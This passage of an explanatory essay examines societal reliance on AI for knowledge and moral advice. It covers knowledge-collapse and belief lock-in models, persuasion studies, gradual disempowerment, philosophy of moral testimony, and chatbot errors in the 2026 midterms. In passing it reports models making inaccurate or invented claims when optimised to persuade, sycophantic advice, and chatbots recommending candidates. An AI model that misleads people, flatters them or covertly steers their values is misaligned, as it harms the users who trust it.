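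*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could also learn from an AI that tracked the population's average belief. The paradox remained unless people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed. This helps only where people find out that an answer has failed, and Shaw and Nave's participants were about as confident in the AI's wrong answers as in its right ones.

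### Acemoglu's weaker reasons to learn

Peterson's argument is about which knowledge people encounter, while Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar ask why anyone would go on producing knowledge at all. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, as well as specific knowledge about the case, such as this patient's symptoms. Specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.
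- People who work on a case learn about both. They benefit from solving the case, but hardly at all from what they add to everyone's general knowledge.
- AI supplies specific advice and adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

Accurate AI advice gives people less reason to work on cases themselves. They decide better today, but they contribute less to general knowledge, which is also what makes the AI's advice useful. The model measures the stock of general knowledge by its precision, which changes from one period to the next like this:

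1 / next stock = 1 / (current stock + new contributions) + change in the world

With a stock of 4, contributions of 1 and a change of 0.05, the stock stays at 4. If AI halves the contributions, the stock falls to about 3.7 in the next period and eventually settles at about 2.9. But a smaller stock also makes work on specific cases less rewarding, so people contribute still less. If their effort responds strongly enough and the AI is accurate enough, the stock falls to zero.

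In this model, some improvement in AI can make people better off, but beyond a certain accuracy the long-run loss outweighs the immediate gain. The MIT Stone Center describes the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents while general knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help in the model, so trying them first would have far fewer drawbacks.

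*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort. Total collapse can be a stable outcome only if a 10 per cent fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by more than a third when general knowledge is already scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure whether people respond that strongly, and people who learn out of curiosity or professional pride may not.

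In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical cohorts whose lives never overlap. Real communities contain older people who pass on what they know, and their members differ in how they value learning. Robbins argues that including these features would change the model's central results about stability.

The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is also too strong, since AI already helps scientists design new proteins, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge. In their extension where AI generates some general knowledge, the trap remains if AI can't fully replace human effort, but people caught in it keep some general knowledge.

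A milder loss is more plausible than total collapse, and some evidence supports it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turn to AI instead. Reading and writing on Wikipedia have also fallen for subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But less activity does not necessarily mean less knowledge, since programmers may only have stopped asking questions that others had already answered.

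### Qiu's lock-in

Qiu and colleagues study lock-in, in which a group could become permanently attached to a false belief. In their model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes their own imperfect measurements, tells the AI their current belief, and receives a summary of everyone's beliefs.

People treat the AI's summary as independent evidence, although their own beliefs helped to produce it. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become more confident. The AI then learns from their greater confidence and passes it on to everybody, who count the same evidence again.

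Whether this gets out of hand depends on trust, where 1 means treating another's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. The group locks in when

number of people × the AI's trust in people × people's trust in the AI > 1

In a group of 100 people, levels slightly above 0.1 for both kinds of trust are enough to cross the threshold. The group's estimate approaches the truth below the threshold, but above it the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong estimate, even though its members keep making good measurements.

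Lock-in is proven to be certain under these assumptions, but people may not meet them. Someone who knows that a chatbot learned from people like her can give less weight to its agreement with her. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in a source may grow more slowly than the number of people behind it, and that fact-checking and abilities AI gains independently of people work against lock-in. Their theorem also doesn't establish how far from the truth the group ends up, and a small permanent error might do little harm.

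They also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. However, the same small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both the people and the authority, and its instructions set how much each person trusted the authority. The simulation illustrates how lock-in could happen but is weak evidence that real people would behave this way.

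The team analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. On their main measure, variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. It also turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts if newer versions had learned from users' earlier conversations.

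When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after the updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and can't yet explain the drops. Messages are also an imperfect guide to beliefs, because people may ask a chatbot a narrower range of questions while their opinions stay the same.

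The design of the AI may matter as much as people's trust in it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that gathers people's beliefs and feeds them back. Some ways of weighting its training data reliably improve what people learn across many settings, but only if the AI updates slowly enough. Separate AIs trained on local or specialised data improve learning in every setting modelled, and replacing them with a single global AI worsens learning on at least one topic.

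### Whoever shapes the model

Whoever controls a shared source can also influence many people at once. If a thousand human advisers slant their advice, they will probably do so in different directions, and some of the effects will cancel out. But a company that changes its chatbot's instructions can shift every answer the same way. *Narrowing the Horizon* argues that when a few models distribute most knowledge, a few institutions, often private ones, decide what spreads.

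Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how much language models could change the minds of 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, most of which had instructions to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how much various changes added to the models' persuasive effect.

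| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Selecting the replies likely to be most persuasive (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

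Training a model further after its initial training made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and telling it to use facts made it 27 per cent more persuasive. Personalisation, which many people fear most, made little difference. About 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained a month later.

The methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. When instructed to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimate that a model designed for maximum persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

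Persuasion seems to have depended more on the number of claims than on false ones. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Participants who changed their minds had heard arguments, so in one sense they were persuaded and didn't defer. But nobody can check 25 claims in a conversation of about nine minutes, so they were also taking the model's word for most of the facts.

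A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly. When the AI had to write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

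These experiments probably overstate how much a chatbot influences people in ordinary use. The researchers paid people to discuss politics with models that, in most cases, were trying to persuade them, and the 2025 paper expresses doubt that many people would choose to have such long, dense conversations. It also reports that a small open model, after training in persuasion, could match the older GPT-4o, so the largest companies aren't the only ones that can have persuasive models. The owner of a popular chatbot also has an audience that already trusts the chatbot and comes to it with questions.

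### Losing influence over institutions

People could also lose influence without anybody trying to persuade them. Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position*, argue that even gradual improvements in AI could eventually leave people with little control over their own societies, which they call gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments respond to people partly because they need workers and taxpayers. If AI outcompetes people in almost every role, including decision-making, these institutions will have less reason to respond to them.

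According to Kulveit et al., losses in one area make losses in others more likely, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change affects both the economy and politics. The process doesn't require AI systems to rebel, and they think it could become effectively irreversible.

Widespread deferring to AI could reduce people's influence over collective decisions. Suppose a city's planning officers start to follow an AI's recommendations because it is usually right. Each decision to follow it may be sensible, but after some years the city's plans no longer depend much on what any officer thinks, and residents gain very little by persuading one. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes Subramanyam Sahoo's extension of the argument, in which delegation also erodes people's abilities until they can no longer resist it.

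The same essay replies that Kulveit et al. assume people can still correct institutions that go wrong. If this is less true than they think, the rest of their argument needs re-examining, because it depends on how well institutions serve people today. Residents whom the planning office already ignored would lose less when an AI took over. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption, that AI will keep progressing without interruption.

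Others reply that the state will protect people by redistributing wealth, or that democracy will keep the state responsive. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit calls this a shell game, because each answer passes the burden to another institution that the same process may be weakening. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on a single safeguard without asking whether it would survive, but it doesn't show that all the safeguards would fail together. Citizens keep their votes even if their labour loses its value, and a law can require a human decision even when a machine's would be cheaper. The danger is plausible, but Kulveit gives no measurement of how fast people are losing influence.

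### When a shared source corrects shared mistakes

All these dangers and the main benefit come from many people relying on one source. In the example where a misconception limited the 101 voters to 80 per cent, they needed a source that didn't share the mistake, because adding more voters like themselves couldn't have corrected it.

Breast screening provides evidence of this benefit. In the Swedish trial, radiologists who all used the same program caught more cancers than those without it and raised no more false alarms. The radiologists still read every scan, so this is more like giving the AI some votes of its own than having everyone copy it.

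AI can also correct false beliefs among the public. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to reject conspiracy theories, and research in which it persuaded people to adopt them. The benefit therefore depends on what the AI has learned and what its makers or users tell it to do.

An error in a shared source is also easier to correct than a popular misconception. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose for a common drug, its developer can correct the answer for every user at once, while a rumour has to be corrected one person at a time. But somebody must first notice the mistake, which is less likely if everybody who might have noticed it is asking the chatbot. In *The Human in the Machine*, Yasseri (2025) warns that a group may suppress dissent when an AI joins it as an expert, although AI often improves people's judgement when it acts as an assistant.

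A group can guard against this while still using the AI. Suppose 31 of the 101 voters always answer before seeing the AI's answer. If their errors are independent, their majority is right about 87 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the AI. When that majority disagrees with the AI, the AI is wrong about 43 per cent of the time, compared with its usual 10 per cent. The group can therefore use disagreements to choose which questions to investigate further, though a disagreement alone doesn't settle who is right. This works much less well if the 31 share a misconception, because their majority will then disagree with the AI when the AI is right.

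## Whether moral and political questions are different

The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend who is usually reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many people feel that Eleanor has done something she shouldn't, though few would object to someone who knows nothing about air pressure taking an umbrella because a forecaster predicts rain. If Eleanor did make a mistake, people who take a chatbot's word on moral questions may be making the same one, however good its advice is.

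### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, argues that adults have strong reasons not to take anyone's word on moral questions, even an expert's. In her example, Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong because a friend told her so. Hills thinks morality requires understanding, which includes being able to explain why something is wrong, and Eleanor's lack of it concerns her more than the chance that the friend is mistaken. Because Eleanor can't explain why eating meat is wrong, she also can't tell whether her new belief extends to oysters or eggs.

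Hills and another philosopher, Sarah McGrath, add that deferring reduces the moral worth of the resulting action, because an action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Hills doesn't object to people accepting advice after examining it on its merits, since they are then persuaded and don't defer.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people often defer on moral questions, and are right to. In one example, a couple's parents have offered to help pay for the wedding, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's family for more because they are richer. They ask a friend, because they will have to pay whatever their parents don't and so can't trust their own judgement. Thinking harder might only help them talk themselves into the convenient answer. In other cases the adviser is better at noticing something,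 such as unfairness. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which people learn by seeing many examples.

Sliwa also explains what is wrong in Eleanor's case differently. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about eating meat, so Eleanor could easily have asked another reliable friend and come away with the opposite belief. The same problem arises outside morality, for example when the owner of a disputed Monet asks only one of the experts who disagree about it.

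Sliwa's argument is convincing for single decisions. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) similarly argues that moral testimony may give people knowledge without understanding, but that this doesn't show they would do better to ignore it. Hills's concern applies more strongly to a habit of deferring. A couple who ask a friend to settle every quarrel may never learn to recognise unfairness themselves, unless the friend also explains the answers.

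### A chatbot as moral adviser

Hills objects to deference because of its effect on the person who defers, so the objection applies to a chatbot's verdict as much as to a friend's. It doesn't apply if Eleanor asks a chatbot for the best arguments on each side and then makes up her own mind.

Sliwa's defence depends on the adviser not sharing the asker's bias. A chatbot has nothing to gain from the wedding, but if it is sycophantic it may side with the couple anyway. The couple would get a more useful answer if they described the situation without revealing that the wedding was theirs.

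People who defer to an adviser need a reason to think it is reliable. If two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can settle the matter, but there is no comparable test for moral questions. McGrath argues that this makes it hard to identify moral experts, because people can check someone's moral answers only by using their own moral judgement. Sliwa replies that people can't independently check their own judgement either, so the lack of a check is no reason to prefer it to an adviser's. Sliwa's point is correct, but it doesn't give people a reason to prefer a chatbot's judgement to their own.

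Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, compare moral advice with face recognition. A system that has learned from enough clear photographs of Barack Obama can also recognise him in blurred ones, and researchers can confirm this because they know who is in each picture. The system may fail on Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, if it learned from few photographs of him. An AI that handles easy moral questions well may likewise succeed or fail on hard ones, but nobody has a set of known correct answers to check it against. If most of the people it learned from undervalue old people, it probably will too, and more data from the same people won't correct this.

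People can still test a moral adviser in some ways, such as trying it on easy cases. Delphi, a research system trained on many people's moral judgements, classed genocide as wrong, but "okay" if it created jobs. People can also check an adviser's coherence by rewording a question and seeing whether the answer changes. *Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025) includes coherence in its framework for deciding whether to trust an AI's moral judgement, along with expertise, sensitivity and transparency. After a year, people can look back at the advice they took and apply Zagzebski's test of whether a belief survives later reflection. These tests are better at exposing bad advisers than at identifying good ones, because an adviser can be consistently wrong, and its advice may have shaped the values that people later use to assess it.

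### How AI advice moves moral judgement

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023).

They then showed Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge a trolley problem. In one version, someone can switch a runaway trolley to a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge. In both versions, people approved of the sacrifice more often if the advice favoured it, and in the bridge version the majority view depended on the advice. Telling people that the advice came from ChatGPT rather than an unspecified "moral advisor" made little difference.

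Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice. But the judgements they thought they would have made also varied with the advice they had read, so many of them must have been mistaken.

The experiment probably overstates the effect on ordinary readers. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, and people who hadn't taken in the advice were presumably less influenced by it. Every participant received advice, so the results show the difference between opposite recommendations, not how far either moved people from their own view. ChatGPT also gave arguments, which may have persuaded some participants.

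*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. It didn't influence every decision, and those based on negative emotions were especially resistant. People with a stronger fear of being wrong were more easily influenced by both experts and AI, but this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI.

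A more consistent model could still lean in one direction. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study that gave 13 moral dilemmas to four models from 2024 and to 285 Americans. The models were more likely than the people to favour doing nothing. The direction can change when a company updates its model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that from one version to the next, ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian, meaning more concerned with the total good. Someone who deferred to ChatGPT on such questions would have changed their moral views without hearing a new argument.

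### What high ratings measure

People tend to rate AI's moral reasoning highly. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans without revealing which were which. Participants rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure. However, undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the result to GPT-4's style.

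In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column *The Ethicist*. According to Scientific American, the 900 raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that they saw no significant difference in nuance.

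Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced the problem of style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. Their raters included members of the public, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy. They rated GPT-4's advice and Appiah's about equally useful, and when they had to choose between them without knowing the source, they picked GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. In a second study, 642 people each considered five of the column's dilemmas under one of three conditions.

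| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring the human |
|---|---|
| The dilemmas only | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the sources named | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the sources hidden | 46.3% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people are less averse to AI's ethical advice once they have seen how good it is. But they asked the two groups different questions. People who saw only the dilemmas said whom they would prefer to ask, while people who saw the advice said which advice was more useful. Someone could find a chatbot's reply more useful and still prefer to take a moral problem to a person.

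All these studies measure how good the advice seems. Researchers can compare a popular diagnosis with what the patient turned out to have, but on moral and political questions they can only compare people's opinions of the advice. If most people share a moral blind spot, advice with the same blind spot will score well.

### The case of the "Claude Boys"

In late 2024 a joke on the social network X described high-school students who "live by the Claude and die by the Claude", constantly asking the chatbot what to do. Hundreds of people online then adopted the role. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* treats the joke as a warning and sets out the serious argument for living this way, which runs roughly as follows:

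1. People decide better when they consult the record of similar cases than when they trust their own impressions.
2. People are poor moral judges. One identifiable victim moves them more than thousands of statistical ones, and their intuitions evolved for life in small tribes.
3. People fail to coordinate on problems such as climate change, and often make choices that leave them worse off by their own standards.
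4. AI could do better in all these respects.
5. So people ought to defer to AI, and not merely use it as a tool.

Premise 1 holds for insurers and engineers because they have records of how earlier cases turned out, but nobody has a comparable record of which broken promises were justified.

Premise 2 is plausible, but AI that learns from people may pick up the same faults. Cosmos Institute also argues that the premise counts against its supporters, because people who have almost no idea what the best future would be can't be confident that a machine should maximise expected value. Maximising expected value means choosing the option with the best average outcome, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

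Premise 3 combines two problems. An AI could help someone stick to a diet, but if it also shapes what they want, their satisfaction doesn't prove that it served them well. Coordinating people through an AI would require even those who disagree with it to follow it. That raises the question of who should rule, which is separate from the question of whom to believe.

Premise 4 is the least certain for moral questions, because of the missing answer sheet.

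Cosmos Institute would reject the conclusion even if every premise were true. It argues that a good life is more than a set of good outcomes, because people develop by making choices and learning from their mistakes. It adds that some values can't be measured on a single scale, and that obligations to family and friends lose their character if an outside system decides how to meet them. A father in hospital might well be less touched by his daughter's visit if he learned that a chatbot had told her to come.

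This is a good argument against handing over most of one's decisions. Sliwa is also troubled by such cases, and describes a woman with so little confidence that she defers to her husband on every moral decision. The argument is weaker against asking occasionally, since it would also count against the couple who consulted a friend about their wedding. Learning from one's own mistakes is also less appealing when someone else suffers the consequences.

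### Being right and being in charge

Estlund (2007) argues in *Democratic Authority* that knowing which policies are best does not give anyone the right to rule. He calls the opposite assumption the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. By the same argument, an AI that knew which policies were best would not thereby gain the right to rule, and neither would anyone who followed it.

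Most citizens have never consented to their government, so Estlund looks for another basis for its authority. He proposes that a political justification must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. A reasonable view can be mistaken, but some views, such as the view that one race should rule the others, don't count as reasonable. Even if one religion is true, its followers can't justify ruling everyone else by appealing to its truth, because other people can reasonably doubt it.

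Accuracy still matters in this theory. Tossing a coin would be a fair way to make laws, but nobody would accept it. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner he believes is innocent, because a proper trial binds him even when its verdict is wrong. Trials have this authority partly because they tend to reach the right verdict. Democratic laws bind people in a similar way if the procedure that produces them does better than chance and is generally acceptable.

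The economist Bryan Caplan objects, in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), that "because I know best" is a much better reason to be in charge than "because there are more of us". In *On Bosses*, also in Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund accepts that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate, but denies that knowing best makes them so. *Political Authority and Expertise* adds the practical difficulty that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise.

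Suppose a housing officer refuses a family a council flat because an AI ranked other applicants higher. A patient who asks a chatbot about a headache has chosen to consult it, but this family hasn't. The officer can't justify the refusal just by saying that the AI is usually right, because her authority comes from the rules she works under. If the council has debated and published those rules, and the AI only estimates how well each applicant meets them, its accuracy improves her decisions. If the AI also determines how much a child's illness should count relative to years on the waiting list, it is making a choice that belongs to the council.

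Asking the public to help train the AI would not solve this. Schuster and Kilov consider whether past substance abuse should affect someone's place in the queue for an organ. If the question were settled by public debate and a referendum, even the losing side would have a reason to accept the result. They would have much less reason to accept the decision of an AI trained on thousands of people's judgements about imaginary patients, because those people couldn't have known what rule they were helping to create. A council could remove part of this objection by voting on the AI's rule, but only if somebody could state the rule clearly enough to debate it.

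### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

American voters consulted chatbots about both facts and values before the midterm elections of November 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. Twenty-one per cent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12 per cent to find out how to vote, and 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for. The figures depend on the question asked. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans had looked up election information with AI.

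Some of what voters learned was wrong. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9 per cent of the services' answers about voting logistics in October were inaccurate or outdated, and that 5.9 per cent contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

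If the 12 per cent who used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote each asked one question, and the test results were typical, about 7 adults in every 1,000 would have received a potentially misleading answer. That could matter in a close race. But these are ordinary errors of fact about things like registration deadlines, which have an official answer that a voter can find on the election office's website.

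A recommendation about whom to vote for is harder to check. When NPR pressed five chatbots, four listed candidates to vote for. Suppose a voter must choose between a candidate for governor who promises lower taxes and one who promises more teachers. A chatbot may be wrong about what they promised, which she can check, or about what the tax cut would cost, which economists can estimate. But how much lower taxes matter compared with more teachers is a value judgement, and a chatbot that only names a candidate makes that judgement for her without saying so.

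A voter can decide for herself what matters most to her, then give the chatbot those priorities and ask how each candidate's record fits them. This works only if the chatbot isn't also steering her toward different priorities, and some models are good at persuasion. An election office can't correct a slight bias in a chatbot's recommendations the way it can correct a wrong deadline.
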